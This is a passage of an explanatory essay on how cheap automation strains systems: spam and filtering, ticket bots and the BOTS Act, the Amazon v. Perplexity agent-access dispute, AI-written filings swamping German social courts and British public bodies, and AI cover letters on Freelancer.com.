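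Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, was so optimistic about ideas of this kind that he predicted in January 2004 that spam would be "solved" within two years. That same year, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be to hold back a spammer who uses stolen computers. The two answers were similar. Using records from a large internet provider, they found that puzzles this hard would prevent a significant number of legitimate senders from carrying on as before.

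Suppose a spammer controls a million hijacked computers, and the aim is to limit them to 100 million messages a day in total. Each computer can then send at most 100 a day, so each puzzle must take about 14 minutes to solve. A school that wants to email 1,000 parents from one computer would need ten days.

Requiring a sender's computer to solve a puzzle for each email fails because spammers use other people's computers. Debin Liu and Jean Camp suggested in 2006 making the puzzles easy for senders with a good reputation, such as a school, and hard for everyone else. But a mail provider that already knows which senders are trustworthy can filter out the others, which is mostly what providers did.

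### Laws, takedowns and banks

The American CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 bans false sender details and misleading subject lines. It requires commercial emails to include a postal address and a way to unsubscribe. It doesn't require the recipient's consent, so a company may email anyone until they object. The Act also overrode stricter state laws, including a California law that would have required consent in advance, and it gave ordinary recipients no right to sue.

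The law changed how legitimate companies behave, and it is one reason newsletters have an unsubscribe link. It had much less effect on spammers who were already breaking other laws by hijacking computers. Congress also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to consider a "do not email" list like the one for telephone calls. The FTC advised against it in 2004 because spammers could use the list to find working addresses.

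Taking down the spammers' equipment had larger effects. Global email traffic fell by a third when one big spammer was shut down in 2009, according to Conversable Economist. But other operators could build new botnets, and Rao and Reiley warn that proposed remedies often overlook how well spammers adapt.

Spammers found banks harder to replace than domain names or servers. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, traced the spam business from the email to the delivery of the goods, partly by buying from the advertised sites. Three banks handled the payments for 95% of the advertised pharmaceuticals, software and imitation luxury goods in the study. Spammers had many servers to choose from and could register a new domain in minutes, but few banks would accept them as customers. Brand owners and card companies began closing the spammers' merchant accounts, which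 seriously damaged some of the businesses.

### How filtering contained spam, and who pays for it

Early filters looked for suspicious words, and spammers responded by misspelling them. Around 2002, filters began to learn from examples, estimating how likely each word was to appear in spam and combining the estimates. These filters were harder to fool, but a filter that uses only the text can still only infer who sent a message, because email was designed without a way to verify the sender.

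Three standards help email providers authenticate senders. The owner of a domain such as example.com can use SPF to publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, and DKIM to attach a digital signature to each message. DMARC lets the owner tell other providers what to do with messages that fail these checks.

Authentication lets an email provider link a message to its sender's reputation. Once the provider knows that a message really came from example.com, it can consider how many people marked that domain's earlier messages as junk. Authentication alone doesn't stop spam, because a spammer can register a domain and sign every message correctly. Since 2024 Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to use all three standards, offer one-click unsubscribing for marketing mail, and keep their spam complaint rate below 0.3%.

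Spammers still send enormous amounts of email, but most people see little of it. Filtering contained the harm without charging people to send email. Providers pay for the servers and engineers, and recover the money from subscribers and advertisers. Filtering also harms legitimate senders when it wrongly discards their messages.

Filtering also favours large providers. Suppose a spammer sends a million messages, and one recipient in a thousand reports them. A provider with 30% of the recipients will receive 300 reports, and can protect its other users after the first few. A small firm that runs its own mail server for 50 people will probably receive none. Small servers also have trouble sending mail, because large providers have seen too little of it to trust them. Reiley and Rao concluded that these economies of scale helped to concentrate email in a few companies. Those companies now set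 rules, such as Google's 0.3% limit, that also apply to people who don't use them as a provider.

### How much spam AI writes

By April 2025, AI was writing 51% of spam, according to a 2025 Internet Measurement Conference paper by researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago. They studied emails that the security company Barracuda had identified as spam or attacks between February 2022 and April 2025. They trained detectors to recognise AI-written text, assuming that humans wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They also used those older emails to measure how often the detectors mistook human writing for AI writing.

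The Barracuda blog post that Narayanan lists as independent confirmation of the figure describes the same research on the same data, so it is not a second measurement.

The 51% is a share of spam, so it does not show that the total has grown. AI may have added messages or replaced ones that people used to write. Figures from the security company Kaspersky suggest that it mostly replaced them. Spam made up well over half of all email in the early 2010s and just under half in both 2023 and 2024, when the AI-written share was rising quickly. The 51% also leaves out spam that got past Barracuda's filters, and AI may have helped some of it get through.

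Cheap writing would have little effect on the volume of spam because the writing already costs so little per message. If somebody pays $20 for one sales pitch and sends it to ten million people, the writing costs $2 per million messages. AI can reduce that to almost nothing, but the saving is small. AI also makes it cheaper to write a different message to each person, which used to be far too expensive.

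AI also reduces the work of answering replies. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2012 that fraudsters send absurd stories about Nigerian fortunes on purpose. Sending the email is free, but each reply leads to weeks of correspondence, so the fraudster wants to hear only from the most gullible people. An AI agent can carry on thousands of these conversations at once, so a fraudster can send a more believable story and pursue people who would have seen through the old one. This could do a lot more damage even if the number of first emails stayed the same. The Columbia researchers found that AI wrote a smaller share, 14%, of the more targeted attacks they examined, in which someone poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain money.

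### Ticket bots

A mail server can handle more messages if its owner buys more equipment, but a concert hall has a fixed number of seats. Suppose 10,000 fans try to buy 1,000 tickets the moment they go on sale, and each has a 10% chance. If one fan uses a program that responds instantly, that fan is almost certain to get a ticket, and everyone else's chance falls to 9.99%, a change nobody would notice. But if all 10,000 fans pay £2 each for the same program, they each have a 10% chance again, and together they have spent £20,000 for the same number of seats.

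Professional resellers, known as brokers, make the race more unequal because each wants hundreds of tickets. If a £50 ticket sells for £80 elsewhere, a broker can spend up to £30 on getting it without losing money. A limit of four tickets per customer is supposed to prevent bulk buying. To evade it, brokers open accounts under many names and make their connections appear to come from different places.

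The seller can remove the advantage of speed by holding a lottery among everyone who applies within a week. A broker with a thousand accounts would still have a thousand chances, so the lottery works only if the seller can tell when several accounts belong to the same person. Raising the price until demand matches the number of seats would remove the brokers' profit, but it would also exclude fans who could have afforded the original price.

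Some economists defend resale for a similar reason, since it moves tickets to the people willing to pay most for them. Shearer rejects that defence in *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events* (2026) and argues that regulators should treat selling above face value as an unfair practice. The $11 billion is his estimate of what American audiences lose each year to brokers' mark-ups and ticket platforms' service charges combined, so only part of it relates to bots. A price cap would remove most of the reason to use a bot, and the authorities would need to detect sales above the cap rather than the software.

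### The BOTS Act

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act, which the US Congress passed in 2016, prohibits getting around the security measures that a ticket seller uses to enforce purchase limits or keep its queue in order. It also bans reselling tickets obtained this way if the reseller took part or should have known. The act applies to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, and it doesn't ban automated buying as such. The FTC and state attorneys general enforce it.

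They used it rarely at first. The FTC brought its first cases in January 2021, against three New York brokers. The penalties came to $31 million, but the brokers could not afford that and paid about $3.7 million.

Enforcement increased in 2025, after President Trump ordered the FTC to apply the law more rigorously. That August, the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, over about 380,000 tickets bought in little more than a year. In July 2026, Elite Events and Tickets, a Georgia broker, agreed to pay $300,000 (Sicurella, 2026, *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica*). The FTC had accused it of illegally buying and reselling millions of dollars' worth of tickets.

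The largest of these cases began in October 2026, when the government sued the broker REPS & Company. The FTC alleges that the company got around security measures to exceed purchase limits, according to *FTC Sues Ticket Broker REPS & Company Over Illegal Ticket-Buying Tactics* (2026). WSOC-TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026) reports that the broker allegedly used thousands of accounts, bought more than 18 million tickets and made $120 million by reselling them. If that is profit, it is less than $7 a ticket, so the business depended on volume, as spam does. The law had been in force for almost ten years by the time of the suit and had not stopped what the government describes as buying on an enormous scale.

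Another weakness is that Ticketmaster, which sets the purchase limits, also runs a resale site and collects a fee each time a broker sells a ticket there. In September 2025 the FTC sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleging that they knowingly let brokers exceed the limits. Live Nation argues that the FTC is distorting a law against bots and punishing Ticketmaster for what scalpers did to it (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). The court will have to decide whether a company can break this law by failing to enforce its own limits. If not, enforcement will still depend on companies that may earn more when brokers exceed the limits.

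### Amazon v. Perplexity

Ticket brokers use software to buy more than their share of tickets. A personal shopping agent, by contrast, may do no more than its user could do by hand. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are in a dispute over whether a website can still refuse access to such an agent.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account, compare products and buy them. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to label Comet's traffic in a way that would let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon says it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

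Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law that prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the agent in its Comet browser out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that the agent had entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*.

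The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, lifted that order on 4 August. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains the court's reasoning. The law applies to a person or company that accesses a computer. The court held that Comet's assistant is "a tool, not a person", and that the customer uses it to access Amazon from their own computer, so Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals.

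In 2016 the same court had ruled the other way, against Power Ventures, which had users' permission to collect data from Facebook but kept doing so after Facebook told it to stop. The judges compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then turns up at the bank with a shotgun. The bank does not have to let that person in, even though the friend gave permission. The court distinguished the two cases because Power Ventures had itself connected to Facebook, whereas Comet runs on the user's machine.

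Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, so customers who may browse the store and buy a kettle may also use software to help them do it. The company said that Comet keeps passwords on the user's own computer, and it accused Amazon of being "more interested in serving you ads", according to Insurance Journal (2025). Amazon also has its own shopping agents, so a power to exclude other companies' agents could protect it from competition. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, was concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could also make it illegal for journalists and researchers to keep studying online platforms with tools that volunteers allow into their accounts.

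Amazon replies that a customer can give permission only on their own behalf. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which also act for a customer but should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It wants agents to identify themselves, partly so it can tell them apart from attackers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, says website owners need to be able to keep out hostile traffic but tend to claim more control than they need. He adds that if every site could ban any tool it disliked, people would have to check the terms before each visit.

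The comparison with a delivery app is weakest when the agent does only what its user could do. A customer who has Comet buy a kettle takes nothing from other shoppers, because Amazon can order more kettles. Amazon may lose some advertising revenue, but it would also lose that if the customer ignored the advertisements. Amazon's case is stronger when agents use the site more than customers would. A program that checks a price every ten seconds visits the page 8,640 times a day, and letting a customer use the site does not imply allowing that. If the product is scarce, the agent also competes with other shoppers to buy it first, as a ticket bot does. A website could allow agents and limit how much each customer does through them, but it would need a reliable way to tell which customer an agent is acting for.

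Goldman sees a connection with a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster successfully sued RMG, a company that supplied brokers with ticket-buying software. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, while RMG passed their requests through many internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. If the person who runs a tool is always the one responsible, Ticketmaster should perhaps have sued only the brokers. He suggests that the two results are compatible if a supplier becomes responsible once it provides enough help, although nobody yet knows how much help that takes.

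The Ninth Circuit limited its decision to the meaning of "access" in this law and on these facts, and said Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, so Comet could continue to shop on Amazon while the lawsuit went on.

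Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed a new version of its complaint, in which it also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The evening before, it had begun blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed". Under the August ruling, it is the customer who accesses the store, so a customer who sends an agent there may also be breaking the contract.

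## AI-written complaints, claims and requests to government

A shop can try to keep AI agents out, as Amazon has, but a court or benefits office usually has to deal with everything people send it, and the law often sets a deadline for the reply. Even when letters take no effort to write, officials can't just ignore some of them.

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define agentic flooding as what happens when AI agents cause a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service that substantially strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents because most can now search the web. Their definition of services includes courts, public consultations and requests for official documents.

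Flooding can mean more requests or longer ones. Suppose a council receives 100 parking appeals a week, each two pages long. If 300 people appeal, or the same 100 each send six pages, officials have to read 600 pages a week instead of 200. Limiting how often each person may appeal can reduce the number of appeals, but not their length.

### What agents make easier

Researchers in public administration use the term "administrative burden" for how hard it is for a person to deal with government. In 2015, Moynihan, Herd and Harvey divided it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Schmitz and colleagues match each to things agents can do.

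For a woman who has given up work to look after her father, learning costs are the effort of finding out that a carer's benefit exists, understanding the rules and working out whether she qualifies. An agent can read the rules and compare them with her circumstances. Compliance costs are the work of applying, such as filling in the form, finding her father's medical letters and replying before the deadline. An agent can draft the text, attach the documents and keep track of the dates. Psychological costs come from explaining her father's illness to one official after another, waiting without news and perhaps being refused. An agent that remembers the case can do much of the following up with officials for her.

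Making requests a little easier can bring in many more of them. When Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports rose by 33%, according to research that Schmitz and colleagues cite.

Agents may also get people larger payments by making their applications more complete, much as an accountant can get a client a larger tax refund. This would give companies a reason to make claims on people's behalf. Claims management firms already send standard letters in bulk about delayed flights and personal injuries, in return for a share of the money. With agents, they could also send claims in bulk that have to be written individually.

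### The evidence that flooding is happening

Schmitz and colleagues looked for cases in 12 countries, including Brazil, Estonia, Japan and the United States. In each country they covered the same 13 areas of government, such as health, tax and immigration. They used a language model with web search to list 2,288 services that might be affected. They used other runs of the model to collect evidence and criticise it, and a human reviewer made the final decision on each case.

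A case needed a specific and plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement by the government or a reputable outside source that AI was involved. Only 84 cases, in 11 jurisdictions, met all three criteria.

Officials themselves cited AI in 58 of the 84 cases (69%). In 87% of cases, a language model cheaply wrote legally sophisticated text, usually for a person who did the rest by hand. Requests had become more complex in 76 cases (90%) and more numerous in 50 (60%). Both changes occurred in 42 cases, and only eight cases involved more requests without more complex ones.

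The large share of long, complicated letters may partly reflect which AI-written submissions officials notice. A clerk can guess that AI wrote a ten-page complaint, with citations, about a missed bin collection, but a form with boxes only for a name, a date and an amount looks the same whether an agent or a person fills it in.

Schmitz and colleagues don't claim to show that AI caused any of the surges, or how common flooding is. They have yearly figures for only 25 of the 84 cases, and some of the rises began before ChatGPT's release. Сизов (2026), in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, describes most of the 84 cases as roughly flat until 2022 and rising ever faster since, but the study has too few yearly figures to support that.

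The main reason to take the attributions to AI seriously is that officials and journalists in many countries and many kinds of service have made them. But they may not have reached this conclusion independently, since they read similar news about AI, and an office with a growing backlog would often rather blame chatbots than its own decisions or staffing. The attributions are better evidence when officials can describe what they see in the letters, as judges in Germany do.

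### German social courts

Germany's social courts settle disputes over benefits, pensions and public health insurance. They are meant to be easy to use, so people don't need a lawyer and rarely have to pay anything. An ordinary claim can take more than a year, so someone who can't wait may ask for an urgent provisional ruling.

Schmitz and colleagues report that some of these courts largely attribute a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and that some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. A judge reading a page a minute would need about 67 hours to read 4,000 pages.

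The 55% rise appears to cover only urgent applications. The NRV, a German judges' association, cites the same legal news site as Schmitz and colleagues, but says the figure is for urgent applications in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia (NRV 2026). Ordinary claims there rose by only 9%, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026), and were still about a quarter below their 2018 level.

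The court in Duisburg, one of eight social courts in the state, published detailed figures in Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026).

| Year | Ordinary claims | Urgent applications | Full-time-equivalent judges | New cases per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10,146 | 861 | 32.5 | 339 |
| 2022 | 9,535 | 861 | 30.6 | 340 |
| 2023 | 9,528 | 807 | 31.9 | 324 |
| 2024 | 8,865 | 705 | 31.3 | 306 |
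| 2025 | 9,770 | 1,080 | 29.4 | 369 |

Urgent applications rose by 53% in 2025, mostly in the second half of the year. The court thinks AI was largely responsible. Many applicants had no lawyer, and judges regularly found that the applications relied on invented laws or rulings. The texts were often so long that the legal point was hard to find.

Some of the extra work per judge has nothing to do with AI, because the court had fewer judges in 2025 than in 2024. If it had kept them all, new cases per judge would have risen to 346 instead of 369, so the loss of judges explains about a third of the increase. The court also received more urgent applications about basic income support in 2016 (1,273) than in 2025 (728).

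The court also coped fairly well. Its backlog grew by 4%, but the average ordinary case took 13.7 months, down from 14.8 the year before. Urgent cases took about seven weeks in both years.

The figures for 2026 are more worrying. Sell (2026) reports in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* that urgent court applications in disputes with jobcentres, which pay basic income support, were 125% higher from January to July than in the same months of 2025. Ordinary claims rose by 19%, and objections, which people send to the jobcentre before going to court, rose by 31%. In August the president of the Federal Social Court warned in an interview with Rath (2026), *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, that urgent cases written with AI could block the courts.

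Sell also reports that growing financial pressure on people with low incomes may be a cause, and quotes a campaigner who says jobcentres have become harsher. These explanations are compatible with the one about AI, since hardship gives people a stronger reason to go to court and a chatbot makes it easier. Nobody can say how much each contributes, because the courts don't count AI-written filings. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) explains that people rarely label such filings, so judges have to estimate from experience. They think AI helped write a considerable share of the filings from people without lawyers in basic income cases.

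Many of these people would have trouble finding a lawyer. Germany has about 1,600 specialists in social law, compared with 11,300 in employment law, according to figures members of the Bundestag (2026) cited in a question to the government. Low pay is one reason. Sell notes that under the state's legal advice scheme, a lawyer receives €102 for representing a client against an authority before the dispute reaches court.

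NRV reports that chatbots sometimes tell people to apply to a court before they have asked the jobcentre for the benefit. Others draft an urgent application for unemployment benefit without mentioning that the person must first register as unemployed. Some applicants then ignore the court's requests for documents because they are relying on the chatbot to run the case. These applications take up judges' time and are unlikely to get the applicants any money.

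### Freedom-of-information requests in Australia

People can ask to see official documents under freedom-of-information laws without a personal stake in them. Officials have to find the documents, read them and remove anything confidential, so a one-sentence request can take days to answer. Schmitz and colleagues classify the Australian case as a rise in the number of requests, not in their complexity.

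Australia abolished its application fee for freedom of information requests in 2010. In 2025 the government proposed to bring fees back, citing a wave of AI-generated requests. Opposition and independent politicians called the plan undemocratic, according to a *Guardian* report cited by Schmitz and colleagues. The bill would also have banned anonymous requests and let agencies refuse any request that needed more than 40 hours of work.

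A fee is better suited to this kind of flooding than to the German kind, because it makes sending hundreds of requests expensive. But it would also discourage requests that benefit other people, such as a journalist's request for records of wasteful spending. Claims that bots are to blame also deserve more doubt when they come from a government than from a court, since ministers have their own reasons for wanting fewer questions.

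### British ombudsmen, councils and MPs

Complaints to the British housing ombudsman, which handles disputes between tenants and their landlords, rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, Сизов reports. ChatGPT arrived at the end of 2022, but a new law had also made it easier to reach the ombudsman that October. Until then, tenants whose landlord had rejected their complaint had to wait eight weeks or go through an MP, councillor or tenant panel before the ombudsman would consider it. Complaints might therefore have risen a good deal without any AI.

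By late 2026 other public bodies were reporting similar trouble, which the press called "AI clog". The most detailed account is a November *Guardian* report, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026). An organisation of local government lawyers said that most complaints were now ten times as long as before, and that the longest known one was about 200 pages. A senior caseworker for an MP said that about half of the office's emails involved AI to some degree. The GMB union, which represents MPs' staff, said that caseloads in some offices had at least doubled.

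Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom-of-information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above the previous peak. Where letters have become ten times as long, the extra length adds far more reading than a 5% rise in the number of letters would. The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees freedom of information, said that AI-written requests are often repetitive and contain irrelevant comments or invented facts, so staff struggle to tell what the person wants to know. Some letters cite foreign court cases that don't apply in Britain.

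These accounts are mostly statements from overworked staff and their representatives, with few figures. But they agree with one another, and some come from routine documents. *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) reports that a Welsh council, Rhondda Cynon Taf, noted the probable use of AI to write complaints in its annual report on social services complaints. Staff can't throw out long letters unread, since any of them may contain a real grievance. A missed care visit is just as serious when a chatbot has added three pages of irrelevant law to the complaint.

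### Valid claims that people never made

Most of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues found involved ordinary people acting in good faith, and many of them were probably right. But some people acted in bad faith, including some in Brazil who applied for disability benefit with medical certificates forged with AI. In the United States, organised campaigns have challenged voters' registrations in bulk.

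Germans filed about half a million objections to jobcentre decisions in 2025. Sell reports that jobcentres corrected their decisions at least partly in between a quarter and a third of completed objections, and that the authority's own errors or omissions were the decisive reason in 51% of those cases. If these rates apply to all half a million, jobcentres corrected at least 125,000 decisions, about 64,000 of them because of their own mistakes. People who gave up before objecting got no correction, even if they had a strong case.

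The old friction was worst for the people who most needed the money. Schmitz and colleagues cite research that it disproportionately deters poorer people, those with weaker digital skills and other vulnerable people. A retired teacher can write a persuasive appeal in an evening, but someone who left school at 15 or is still learning German may not manage it at all. The Duisburg court names language barriers as one reason applicants turn to AI.

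Some governments know that such burdens keep people from claiming, yet tolerate or even deliberately maintain them. Budgets can come to depend on people not claiming. Suppose 100,000 people are entitled to £1,000 a year but only 60,000 claim it, so the government sets aside £60 million. If agents help another 30,000 eligible people claim, the cost rises to £90 million. The extra £30 million is a transfer from taxpayers to people who were owed it, so only the cost of handling the claims is a loss to society as a whole.

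How much good the extra claims do depends on how many of them are valid, which the overall success rate may not show. Suppose 33 of every 100 claims used to succeed. If the number of claims then rises to 155 and the success rate falls to 28%, about 43 succeed. About 10 more people therefore receive something they were owed, but only about 19% of the 55 extra claims succeeded, even though the overall rate fell by just five percentage points.

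It's still unclear whether the new claims are much weaker than the old ones. In Saxony, claimants won 21.2% of the ordinary cases that judges decided in 2025, down from 23.4% in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen. If judges decided 10% more cases and the older kind of claim did as well as before, a fall of that size would mean almost none of the additional claims succeeded. But the rate had already fallen from 26.3% in 2022, and many of the cases decided in 2025 date from before the surge. The figures also leave out more than 1,400 cases in which the authority gave in before a ruling.

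### Which services are most exposed

Schmitz and colleagues propose a risk matrix, a chart that plots how likely a service is to be flooded against how much damage the flooding would do.

Flooding is more likely if capable agents are widely available and can use the service's website or forms. It's also more likely if a successful request is worth a lot, and if applying used to take so much effort that many people didn't bother. A hard limit on requests, such as one tax return per person per year, lowers the risk however good agents become.

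The damage depends first on how well the service can handle extra work. Standard forms and digital identity checks help because they let software process simple cases. The damage is greater if the law requires a full response to every request, if the budget assumes that few eligible people will apply, or if each successful request is expensive, as when it leads to a court hearing.

Urgent applications to German courts are vulnerable to AI-driven overload on nearly every count. A free chatbot can write one, applying used to be difficult without a lawyer, and a successful applicant may get money for rent. The court accepts text of almost any length, and a judge has to consider each application quickly. Requests for a new recycling bin would be much less vulnerable, because the form takes two minutes without AI, people have little reason to ask for several bins, and an unnecessary request costs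 the council little.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the near-term risk is highest for services that are financially attractive and have relied on complexity to limit demand, such as courts and tax offices. This is a reasonable inference from the more severe cases they found, but they have not tested whether the matrix predicts which services will have trouble.

### Suppressing demand or adding capacity

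A government can respond by reducing the number of requests or by increasing its capacity to handle them. Schmitz and colleagues divide each strategy in two.

| Response | Examples | How soon it can work | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add friction | Fees, caps, appointments in person | Often at once | Keeps out people with little money or skill |
| Reduce the expected benefit | Smaller payments, narrower eligibility, fines for failed applications | Usually after a new law | Can hurt people with valid claims and may not reduce the workload |
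| Redesign the service | Standard forms, identity checks, payments without an application | Often after years | Expensive and needs several agencies to cooperate |
| Use AI to process requests | Sorting letters, drafting replies, handling routine cases | Sooner for single steps than for whole decisions | Legal limits, errors, dependence on suppliers |

Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the 84 cases. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added friction in 14 and made small redesigns in 13. Japanese officials used internet addresses to block some submissions to a public consultation. The Netherlands stopped middlemen who objected to property tax valuations for homeowners from collecting fees on certain kinds of request. Homeowners kept the right to object.

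Fees are the most contested response. On 20 November 2026, the justice ministers of the German states called for measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee", as taz reported. *Justizministerkonferenz 2026* (Schebitz, 2026) describes the fee as a personal contribution for urgent applications written with AI. Saxony's courts have received claims of up to 300 pages, and the state's justice minister was considering a fee for claims in general, according to *Bericht* (Die Sachsen News, 2026).

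A fee that applied only to AI-written applications would be hard to collect, because judges can't reliably identify them and applicants would have a reason to hide that they used AI. It would also charge people who used a chatbot because they couldn't find a lawyer.

A general fee avoids that problem but may keep out people with strong cases. Suppose an urgent application costs €30, and the court returns the money if the applicant wins. Someone with a one-in-three chance of winning would lose €20 on average, which is little compared with the chance of several hundred euros a month. If everyone could pay the fee upfront, it would deter only people with a very weak case or very little to gain. But someone whose benefits have stopped may not have €30 this week, however strong their case is. The court could exempt people on low incomes, but they bring most disputes over basic income support,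 so the fee would then deter few applicants in those disputes. People on low incomes would also have to fill in another form to prove that they were exempt.

A fee per application also doesn't discourage long submissions, since a 4,000-page letter would cost the same as a two-page one. Some British bodies have set word limits on complaints or required people to use a fixed template. These measures are fairer than a fee because they don't depend on what people can afford. They may still disadvantage someone with a complicated case and nobody to help summarise it.

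Courts can also act against one extreme user without restricting everyone else. beck-aktuell's *Mein Justizpostfach* (2026) reports on a man who sent more than 180,000 pages through the German justice system's online mailbox until a Berlin court stopped him. The report doesn't attribute the pages to AI. This approach works against a few prolific senders, but not when thousands of people each send one long application.

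Adding capacity to handle requests avoids shutting people out. Wiltshire Council, in England, was considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies. In some cases, a resident's chatbot would expand three sentences into four pages, and the council's chatbot would condense them back into three sentences. A short form would make both steps unnecessary and reduce the risk of losing an important detail. Governments can also pay some benefits automatically to people whose records already show that they qualify, so those people don't need to write an application.

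Schmitz and colleagues don't think flooding is a severe threat to government, because the effects so far have been moderate and added friction has contained earlier surges that followed new technology. They worry more that governments will add friction by default, since it is the only response that works quickly enough once a surge has begun, and that this will undo much of what agents have done to make services accessible. German ministers began discussing a fee within three months of the study's publication. But urgent cases doubled in 2026, after the period the study's figures cover, so their judgement that the strain is moderate may already be out of date for the most exposed courts.

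They recommend that governments prepare by checking which services are vulnerable, connecting the most exposed ones to digital identity systems, and finding out which responses the law allows. In many places, for example, it is illegal to charge people for applying for welfare. Identity checks would let governments limit how many requests each person sends and fill in information they already have about that person. But neither identity checks nor fees would do much about a single very long letter.

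## Job applications written by AI

A court has to consider every application it receives, but an employer who gets 200 applications for one job can ignore most of them. The employer's difficulty is choosing which ones to read. Cover letters used to help with that, but AI has made them much less useful.

### Why a letter was informative

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how employers can learn about applicants from an act even if it has no value in itself. Economists call this signalling. In his example, a degree that taught nothing useful could still identify able workers, as long as less able people found it so hard to get that the higher wage wasn't worth the trouble.

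A cover letter can show an employer that an applicant knows the trade. Suppose most applicants would spend up to three hours to get an interview, and a convincing, tailored letter gets them one. Someone who knows the trade can write that letter in two hours, but someone who doesn't would need four, so only the first applicant writes one. A letter can also show interest, because an applicant who barely wants the job might give up only one hour for an interview, and so wouldn't spend two on a letter.

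The employer learns from differences between applicants, not from the effort itself. If a tailored cover letter took everyone two hours and they all wanted the job equally, they would all write one and the employer would learn nothing. The same thing happens when AI writes the letter in a minute, except that applicants spend almost no time on it. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *AI is killing the cover letter*, the tailored letter becomes "a prerequisite rather than a differentiator".

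### A trap for two applicants

Suppose two equally good applicants want the same job, which is worth 10 to either of them. If both write their own letters, each has a 50% chance and can expect 5. If only one uses AI, the more polished letter raises that applicant's chance to 70% and lowers the other's to 20%. If both use AI, the employer learns so little from the letters that it sometimes hires neither, and each has a 40% chance.

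| | Other applicant writes unaided | Other applicant uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| **You write unaided** | You 5, other 5 | You 2, other 7 |
| **You use AI** | You 7, other 2 | You 4, other 4 |

Each applicant does better by using AI, getting 7 instead of 5 if the other doesn't use it and 4 instead of 2 if the other does. So both use it, and both end up with 4 instead of the 5 they would have had if neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The applicants could promise each other not to use AI, but neither could check that the other had kept the promise.

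These figures don't include the time that AI saves. If the time an applicant spends writing a letter by hand is worth 1.5, two applicants who don't use AI get only 3.5 each, and both are better off when both use AI. In this example, AI makes them worse off only if the time saved is worth less than 1.

Employers can become part of the same escalation. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of recruiters, found that recruiters and applicants both felt compelled to use AI because the other side did. Recruiters also grew suspicious of applications that matched the job description too closely and relied on "gut instinct" to reject them, so they may have rejected some people who wrote every word themselves.

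### What happened on Freelancer.com

The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers around the world bid for them. Each bid consists of a price and a short proposal that serves as a cover letter.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. They used a language model to score cover letters from 0 to 18, mainly on whether the worker had read the job description and understood the task. Click records showed that before ChatGPT, workers took an average of about a minute and a half between opening a job post and applying.

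Even that small effort helped predict how well a worker would do the job. Workers who took longer sent more tailored letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A letter one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting their price by $26, on jobs that typically paid about $100.

By 2024, the same improvement was worth only $15, and a better letter no longer predicted a better result. Among workers who used the website's own AI tool, those who spent the least time tended to send the most tailored letters. The letters' scores varied more than before, but employers could learn less from the differences.

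The average number of applications per job also rose, from 29 to 63. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the number employers seriously considered rose less, from about 12 to 17, so a typical application became less likely to be read at all.

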